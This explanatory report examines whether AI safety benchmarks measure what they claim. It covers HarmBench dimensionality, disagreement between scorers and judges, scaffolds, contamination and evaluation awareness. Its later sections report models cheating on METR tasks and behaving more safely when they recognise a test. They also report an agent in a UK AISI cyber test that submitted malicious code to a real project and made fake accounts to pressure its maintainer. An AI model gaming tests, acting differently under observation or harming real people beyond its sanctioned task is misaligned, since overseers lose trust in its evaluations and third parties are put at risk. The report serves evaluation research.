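Suppose one model passes every standard and contextual item but no copyright items, for a score of 298 out of 398. A second model passes every standard item, 99 copyright items and no contextual ones, and also scores 298. The first model will recite song lyrics but refuses every dangerous request on the test. The second complies whenever the request comes with a longer scenario. Anyone worried about weapons would much prefer the first model, but the total score does not distinguish between them.

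These two models are invented, so Stewart and colleagues tested whether real answers follow the same division. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and compared how well each version predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times, hiding different answers each time. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to what the model did. Lower scores are better, and a version that gave every answer a probability of one half would score 0.693.

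| Version of the formula | Levels (θ) per model | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 1 | 0.470 |
| One dimension, equal discrimination | 1 | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with an extra parameter for a minimum pass rate | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two to ten dimensions, without labels | 2–10 | 0.282–0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench's seven harm categories | 7 | 0.255 |

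The largest difference in log-loss, 0.470 against 0.258, overstates the three-dimensional version's advantage. A one-dimensional version with fewer parameters scored 0.330, so the 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit more than a property of HarmBench. It is fairer to compare the three-dimensional version's 0.258 with the best one-dimensional score, 0.322. A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 72 per cent, and 0.258 to 77 per cent. The improvement is modest but consistent, since the three-dimensional version did better in all five rounds.

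Seven dimensions predicted slightly better than three but needed many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three. They claim only that one dimension is too few, not that three is the true number.

The copyright items account for much of the division. Models' levels on standard items correlated at 0.785 with their levels on contextual items, but at only 0.451 with their levels on copyright items. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics would pass an item asking for them, even if it had no tendency to refuse.

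Without the copyright items, a two-dimensional model still outperformed a one-dimensional model in every round, but it lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. It is therefore reasonable to treat a HarmBench score that excludes those items as a rough measure of a single tendency to refuse, except when a decision depends on how a model handles longer scenarios. The results are based on HELM's two judging models and a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's original classifier might have produced a different pattern.

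### Comparing developers item by item

If HarmBench measured only refusal, two models with the same tendency to refuse would have the same chance of passing each item, whoever built them. Psychologists use this idea in a method called differential item functioning, which finds exam questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability. Stewart and colleagues used it to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models.

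The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated level and compared developers only within each band. In an invented example, one band holds eight OpenAI models, six of which pass an item, and four Anthropic models, one of which passes. The odds of passing are 6 to 2 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 9. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard statistical technique, combines these comparisons across the bands into one ratio per item. To decide which ratios were too extreme to be due to chance, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference.

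Thirteen of the 398 items stood out when the researchers estimated a single level for each model, but only one did when they estimated separate levels for standard, contextual and copyright items. This is probably because matching on the total had paired models that were not alike. If two models have the same total, but one reaches it mainly through copyright items and the other mainly through contextual ones, they will differ on many individual items even though neither item type is unfair to either developer.

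The drop from 13 to 1 does not prove that the developers' models behave alike. The researchers estimated the separate levels from the same items they were testing, so the copyright level, for instance, could hide a real difference on copyright. Small groups are another problem, since the ratio in the invented example falls from 9 to 3 if one more Anthropic model passes. Models from one developer also share training methods, so 11 Anthropic models provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would.

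The method also does not show which group is safer. Closed models passed 78 per cent of items and open models passed 51 per cent, yet the method singled out no item when comparing them. An item can be equally fair to both groups even when one group does much better overall.

### Three groups of benchmarks and three kinds of scorer

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated each model's level on each of eight safety benchmarks, then used factor analysis to see which benchmarks were correlated. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent.

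| Factor | Benchmarks | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two refusal benchmarks from different teams, correlated at 0.89, which is good evidence of convergent validity for at least some tests of refusal. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, correlated with both at around −0.7, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put it on the same factor as the refusal tests, with the sign reversed. On this reading, a strict model's gains on refusal tests are offset by its losses on over-refusal tests, and an average that includes more refusal tests than over-refusal tests rewards strictness.

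The other two groups are harder to explain by their content. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, but neither falls in the same group as the other refusal tests, and Do-Not-Answer shares a group with a test of popular falsehoods. The groups may instead reflect how the benchmarks are scored, because they match three broad kinds of scorer. With only eight benchmarks, this match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if shared methods make tests agree, as Desai and colleagues found. The researchers who identified the groups warn that their factor names summarise patterns in the scores and are not necessarily validated constructs. They also could not settle whether there are two factors or three.

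Researchers cannot use existing scores to separate the effects of the scorers from those of the prompts, because the scorers were not chosen independently of the prompts. They would need to grade the same answers in several ways.

### Small pools of related models

A study of benchmarks may include a few dozen models, while exams for people often have thousands of takers. Even if two tests are unrelated, the correlation between their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1) for n independent models. This standard deviation is 0.41 for 7 models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53.

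Wang and colleagues saw in their own work how much a correlation between benchmarks can depend on which models are tested. With seven models, success on R-Judge's safe records had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. This suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out a single developer's models could still shift the 18-model correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

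When many models in a pool are related, the pool provides fewer independent observations than its size suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic built 32 of the 81 models in the HELM data, and 36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If a developer trains ten similar models to be cautious about medical questions, that one decision can look like ten independent observations. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated confidence intervals, which makes the intervals reflect the uncertainty better but does not add any information.

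Estimates for individual items are the least reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that were most discriminating in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 38 per cent of their estimated discrimination. When the researchers added assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the items kept 76 per cent. A benchmark builder who used the first method to choose the most discriminating prompts would have picked many of them by chance.

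A correlation found in one set of models may also not hold in another. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios to measure how often models resorted to blackmail or leaked information. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. When the researchers expanded the set to 40 models, including newer ones, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure that it had changed. Ren and colleagues' 2024 correlations likewise describe 26 chat models, many of them small by today's standards, and would have to be recalculated for current models.

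A small pool of models can still provide useful evidence when the correlation is strong and the researchers had a reason to expect it. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test on 19 models, because both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. After they adjusted for knowledge, the correlation was 0.72. The interval from resampling developers was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but excluded zero. Both tests used OpenAI graders, which could have inflated the agreement, but the correlation fell only to 0.67 when the researchers used a Gemini grader for AgentHarm.

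Anyone who builds a benchmark could run this kind of check. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing time on high-end chips to collect their data, and they have published every answer and score. The builder of a new refusal test could run it on some of the same 53 models and see within days whether its scores correlate with those of existing refusal tests or with mathematics scores instead.

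## Experiments that change how a test is run and scored

Grading the same model answers in several ways can show whether two benchmarks disagree because of their prompts or their scorers, which correlations cannot do. Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT did this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks that take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations, including the five benchmarks as published. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" ones (altered to remove the tendency to refuse), and six other popular variants, including some for finance and medicine.

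Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer. The models ran at a setting that lets answers vary, so a model might refuse a request one time and comply the next. Because the scorers graded the same answers, this variation could not cause differences between their scores. But with only one answer per prompt from each model, the study cannot measure how much a score would change if the models took the test again.

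The last column of the table gives the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | Judging model | What counts as unsafe | ForbiddenQuestions answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
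| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | At least 4 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The answers are the same in every row. In one, the model declines to help a man track his ex-girlfriend's phone but mentions that such apps require a few minutes with the unlocked phone. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would probably count that as an answer, while JailbreakBench's might not flag it because it gives too little detail.

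We can learn very little about the models from the 97 per cent figure, because the same scorer also rated nearly everything unsafe on the other four prompt sets. Its scores can barely distinguish a cautious model from an abliterated one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell take this as a warning that judges can go out of date as models' answers change.

Without that scorer, the ratings still range from 12 to 45 per cent. Three of the scorers use the same judging model but produced ratings of 29, 35 and 45 per cent, so a good part of the spread must come from the rubric, the scale and the threshold.

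### Whether scorers matter more than prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the share of answers rated unsafe varied when they swapped the scorers but kept the same prompts, and when they swapped the prompts but kept the same scorer. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for swapping scorers and 0.099 for swapping prompts. If a model's average is 40 per cent unsafe, a standard deviation of 0.155 means that ratings of 25 or 55 per cent would not be unusual.

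They reasonably call this comparison suggestive. Scorers mattered more than prompts for 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 13 tosses 29 per cent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the gaps gave a p-value of 0.05. The five prompt sets share a source, while the scorers range from very strict to very lenient, so prompt sets with less in common might have reversed the result. The finding does not seem to depend on the broken scorer, because including it would have made the variation between scorers much higher than reported.

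Scorers disagreed least on prompts from StrongREJECT (0.107) and JailbreakBench (0.108), and most on prompts from HarmEval (0.197). StrongREJECT selected questions with specific answers that someone could check. HarmEval kept the prompts that an automatic filter rated as highly toxic, but a toxic question need not have a clearly harmful answer. Even without knowing which scorer is best, a benchmark builder can apply this finding by writing prompts that make it obvious what a harmful answer would contain.

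JailbreakBench's scorer was also the most stable when the prompts changed, with a standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold. However, it rated few answers unsafe, and a rate close to zero can vary less.

### Unstable ranks and disputed categories

A stricter scorer doesn't necessarily change which models look safer, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle varied much more. One finance model moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A bank choosing between specialised models would therefore be comparing the models whose ranks depend most on the test.

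They then applied Campbell and Fiske's method to ten categories of harm. If the tests work, a benchmark's fraud scores, for example, should correlate more strongly with other benchmarks' fraud scores than with its own scores for other harms.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
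| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, and fraud had the widest margin, at 0.03. The margins are small partly because the values in the right-hand column are high. Some of these models had lost their refusals altogether, and a model that complies with everything ranks as unsafe in every category, which makes even unrelated harms look related. The low agreement on privacy is harder to explain. The scorers disagreed most on prompts where a user might ask, for example, how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. The "privacy" category may also cover different things in different benchmarks, since Khan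 and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by their labels.

### The same questions inside an agent

In most benchmarks, a prompt goes straight to the model. Many products instead wrap the model in software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools or splits a task across several calls to the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. He ran the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

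In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. The second adds a critic, another copy of the model that reviews the answer for bias, flattery and errors. The third, map-reduce, breaks a question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

Gringras pre-registered the study, meaning he filed his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and publish the most striking one. He lists his departures from the plan. For example, the items he had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so he replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison.

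Averaged over the benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1 per cent for ReAct and 75.0 per cent with the critic. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the figure by 7.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), to 68.6 per cent.

Much of that drop seems to come from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split up a question, the options almost never reached the calls that worked on it. On the BBQ question about Maria and John, a call might receive only "Who is strong?", without the option of answering that the text does not say. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 40 and 66 per cent for three other models, but nothing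 for Llama 4. A company that deployed a model this way would still get the worse answers, but would be wrong to conclude that the model had become more prejudiced.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy items, where a user states an opinion and the model can agree or disagree, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent.

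### Multiple choice against open answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras compared answer formats directly. He gave five of the models 220 questions, both with and without answer options, and collected 4,400 answers. He had fixed the design before collecting the data but had not registered it.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
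| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, the models looked 5 to 20 points safer when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple choice. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, they scored lower on open-ended questions, which suggests that such questions are not simply easier. The format also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, scoring 57.1 per cent against 42.1 per cent for Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 per cent in open-ended answers.

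So far, the 5 to 20 points measure the combined effect of format and scoring. Models may well be more likely to disagree with a user when the flattering answer is not listed as an option. But software compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while a language model graded the open ones, so lenient grading could account for some of the gap. Another language model checked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient grades. Gringras acknowledges that a blind regrading by people would be a stronger check, but no one has done this yet.

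### A reliability between 0 and 0.879

If someone averages a model's results over several benchmarks and scaffolds, would the average rank the models in the same way after a change of benchmarks and scaffolds? Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient:

G = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance)

The variance between models is how much their averages would differ over all the benchmarks and scaffolds he might have used. The error variance is the part of the observed differences that depends on which ones he used. A coefficient of 1 means this choice makes no difference to the models' relative positions, and 0 means the observed differences come entirely from the choice.

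His estimate was 0.251. He puts the variance between models at about 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. The corresponding standard deviations are about 2.6 percentage points for lasting differences between the models and 4.5 points for the effect of the choice of tests.

The coefficient of 0.251 is very low, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.879. The calculation used only five models, because Gemini had no valid sycophancy data. To estimate the uncertainty, Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random from those five, allowing repeats, and the coefficient varied widely depending on which models he drew. It also rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The data are therefore compatible with a composite score that is worthless and with one that is very good. Gringras has not shown that the composite is unreliable, but he is sensible to conclude that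 nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score, because the person relying on a score should have to show that it is reliable.

Another of his headline figures is that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 per cent of the variance in the answers, while the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5 per cent. Most of the 15.1 per cent reflects differences in difficulty between tests, as models passed 91 per cent of BBQ directly but 34 per cent of the sycophancy items. The tendency of particular models to do well on particular benchmarks is more relevant to choosing a model, and it explains 1.9 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the 1.5 per cent for overall differences between models.

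### Software errors and a conflict of interest

Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model Gringras used to build the testing software and one of the six he tested. Its tendencies could have influenced how the prompts look or how the software reads an answer. When he reran the analysis without Opus, the drop under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear. Opus also had the largest drop of any model under map-reduce, so any advantage from its role in building the software did not prevent a large drop there. Smaller effects could remain, and he asks for a replication with software built by a different model.

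One of the bugs he reports affected a side experiment with commercial agent software. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer, so when a model began with "I can determine that...", the program recorded "I". One product's models tended to answer with a single letter and another's wrote paragraphs, so the first appeared 48 points better on the factual questions. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. He found it by reading the raw answers next to their scores, and says his statistical checks had missed it.

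An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Gringras later regraded the answers with a language model and found that the phrase search had reversed, exaggerated or created four of five exploratory findings. For example, the rate at which the agents' intermediate steps seemed to leak information fell from 39.3 to 4.4 per cent.

### Errors by judging models

Language models are better graders than phrase searches, but their quality varies widely. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one small Llama model classified about 2.46 million outputs three times, with a differently worded instruction each time. All three labels matched for 75.1 per cent of the outputs, so the label depended on the wording for about a quarter of them.

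LLM judges disagree more on some subjects than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. In English, pairs of judges agreed about safety 92 per cent of the time on requests about violence, crime and similar harms, and 74 per cent of the time on requests about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as finance. Chance alone could produce the second figure, because two judges that each called 85 per cent of the answers safe at random would agree 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.60 for violence and crime and −0.04 for advice and decisions, where 0 is the level expected from guessing.

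One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for much of this. It marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. That is as much a difference in policy as an error, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to determine which judgments were right.

A developer might try to settle such differences by writing its policy into the judge's instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges follow such a policy when it differs from what they learned in training, as a policy that counted requests about wine as unsafe would. The judges mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe. They were better at learning new facts, and their F1 score rose by 0.06 on average when the prompt explained recent slang and events. Instructions can change a judge's results, as three rubrics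 did for GPT-4o-mini in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, but a written policy doesn't guarantee that the judge applied it.

Checks against human labels show that some AI judges err mostly by raising false alarms and others by missing real cases. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked a Claude judge on 855 answers from agents with long-term memory and found 112 false alarms and 2 missed cases. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) also reports mostly false alarms for a judge of hate speech, which agreed with people on 87.6 per cent of 900 new texts. But in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. With one set of instructions, the worst of them missed about 14 violations for every false alarm. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form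 Sensitivity* (2026), however, agreed closely with a human annotator (kappa 0.86) on whether 185 answers, in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, complied unsafely.

Answers to attacks seem especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judge models did little better than chance at matching human labels on answers to jailbreaks and direct harmful requests. However, people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. Some of the judges' unanimous verdicts were also wrong, so combining several judges may just repeat a shared mistake.

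These errors can change the size of a reported safety improvement. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested the effect of instructing four medical chatbots to list missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis without it. When one AI judge graded the answers, the rate of unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 points, from 49.3 to 24.7 per cent. When another company's AI judge graded the same answers, the rate fell by 13.1 points. Three physicians also reviewed samples of the answers. The first judge had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45 per cent of those they considered safe.

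The usual correction for scorer error fails here. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent should flag at least 45 per cent of any set of answers, yet this one flagged only 24.7 per cent of those given under the new instructions. Its error rate must have been different for the physicians' samples, some of which Afrasyab, a physician at a Swedish company, had deliberately weighted towards difficult or disputed cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows error rates to vary between kinds of answer, but it still requires rough estimates of those rates. Afrasyab advises treating such results as evidence of the direction of a change, not its size. The new instructions also reduced correct diagnoses on cases with complete information from 80.3 to 50.3 per cent.

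### What to report beside a score

To reproduce a score, another team needs the details in the next table. Khan and Hadfield-Menell list most of the details about the scorer. The rest of the table comes from what went wrong or affected the results in these experiments.

| Detail | What it changed in these experiments |
|---|---|
| The model version that actually answered | Gringras discarded 2,000 answers because an older Gemini model had produced them |
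| The prompts, system instructions, answer format and scaffold | Sycophancy results differed by 19.6 points between formats |
| Sampling settings and limits on answer length | Of 625 empty answers that Gringras excluded, 519 had hit the length limit |
| The rule for extracting an answer | Reading the last answer given, not the first, raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0% |
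| The treatment of unreadable answers | ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if they counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 if they did not count at all |
| The judge's version, settings, full instructions and examples | Rewording the instructions changed a quarter of one judge's labels |
| The rubric, policy text, scale and threshold | With the choice of judge, they moved one set of answers from 12% to 97% unsafe |
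| Agreement with people on current answers, by category | Judges agreed well on violence and no better than chance on regulated advice |
| The rule for combining results | An average change of 0.4 points hid a fall of 16.8 and a rise of 18.8 |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also want developers to disclose which other tests and scorers they considered, why they chose the ones they did, and whether the claim still holds under a reasonable alternative. Otherwise a developer could try five scorers and publish only the most favorable result, while every detail in the table remained accurate. Publishing the raw answers would help most because outsiders could regrade them, but this is risky when the answers contain dangerous instructions.

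Full reporting lets others reproduce a score, but it doesn't show which version of the test is right. That depends on what the score is for. A school that wants its chatbot to stay away from a topic could reasonably count any answer as a failure, as the ForbiddenQuestions scorer does. A team estimating how much practical help a criminal gets would prefer JailbreakBench's demand for specific details. Human labels don't resolve this, because people follow rubrics too. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, which suits a study of a model's willingness to help but not an estimate of the damage. The right question format also depends on the use, since open questions resemble most conversations with a chatbot, while multiple choice is closer to software that sorts job applications into fixed categories.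 Once the use is decided, someone has to check which version best predicts what happens in it. None of these experiments collected the data for that check.

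## Experiments on whether models behave in tests as they do elsewhere

A safety score is useful only if the model behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it. It might not, for three well-known reasons. The test items may have been in its training data, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model in a way that rewards passing the test. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Any of these can raise a score without changing how the model behaves for ordinary users.

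### Leaked test items

Suppose a model would refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests it had never seen, but learned the expected reply to 40 per cent of a benchmark's prompts in training. It passes all of those and 70 per cent of the rest, so it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. The extra 12 points come from memorised replies and don't carry over to requests worded differently. New prompts of the same difficulty would reveal the gap, as new problems did for GSM8K.

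A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers had appeared online in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In some cases the model also recognised which test it was taking and used that knowledge to get the answers.

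A leak would probably damage a safety test differently from a capability test like BrowseComp. The right reply to a request for a bomb recipe is already well known. But if a test checks whether an AI agent heeds a warning halfway through a long job, a published description would reveal what the examiners are looking for. An experiment by OpenAI shows that such information can change the score a great deal.

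### Training for the score

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. If the scored prompts resemble a public refusal benchmark, the model may learn to refuse requests written in that style but still help a man who asks in a chatty message how to get into his ex-girlfriend's phone. This can happen even if no test items leak into the training data. New prompts in the benchmark's style would not reveal the problem, because the model would refuse those too, but a test built in another way might.

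Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that models reason explicitly about what the grader wants, including during reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to satisfy graders will look safe wherever its grader rewards safe answers, and nobody can tell from its score how it would behave without a grader.

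A capability test shows that this kind of behaviour can badly distort a result. METR, an outside testing group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. eWeek, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 that the estimate was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. When METR (2026) discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The figures do not show what caused the cheating, but a safety test whose scorer could not recognise it would have recorded those attempts as successes.

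Training towards a test can also be a good idea if the test is close enough to real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents, turned the failures into tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. It rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Still, how well a test represents real use seems to matter more than whether anyone trained towards it.

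### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, and counting how often it mentions being tested. Hobbhahn reported rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of the test items, then

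observed failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − a)

With awareness at 20.6 per cent, a true rate of 10 per cent would appear as 7.9 per cent, a tolerable error. With awareness at 90 per cent, it would appear as 1 per cent.

Reports differ on whether awareness of being tested rises with every new model. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by the founder of a consultancy, says OpenAI observed in December 2026 that each new generation of its models shows more awareness. But Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The two findings may measure different things. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so fewer mentions do not necessarily mean less recognition.

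To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed awareness and less common when they added it. This is worrying because a model that recognises a test gets a better score than it deserves. OpenAI accepts that awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests, but its later experiment complicates these findings.

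### What OpenAI varied and what it scored

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents on long tasks. During each task, the agent came across something that might matter for safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and had to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' success rates (how often they responded as they should) in these tests and on comparable decisions in real use.

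All six models did worse in the tests, some substantially. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. This alone proves little about awareness, because the test situations may have been harder than the real ones, and whether the two were comparable is a matter of judgement.

Hsu and Arnesen also kept the evaluation the same and changed what they told the agent about it. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

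The 74-point figure comes from SEIKOURI's account of the intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the researchers said the test was checking whether it respected warnings, but 18 per cent of the time when they said the same test was checking whether it resisted prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a file or web page to take control of an agent. A model watching for one could easily mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it, which may explain the low score.

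The 74-point gap is between the score with a helpful hint and the score with a misleading one. Since the hints pushed the score in opposite directions, the score without a hint must lie between the two, so neither hint moved it by the full 74 points. The result also covers only one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither 92 nor 18 per cent is an estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use, where nobody tells it what an examiner is looking for.

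The experiment shows that these scores depend partly on what the model infers about the test's purpose. In this case, those inferences made models look less safe than they were in use. Developers can't rely on that happening, since a model that correctly inferred the purpose would look safer than it is.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was running a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access and some safety filters were off, as was normal for these tests at the time. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action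 against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one case in the other models' 79 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The maintainer was not involved in the challenge, but Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

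An obvious explanation is that the model made an honest mistake about what was real. If so, better information should have stopped it.

### The replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued from the edited summary. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions, so the model could not hurt anyone.

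The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 runs per model. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

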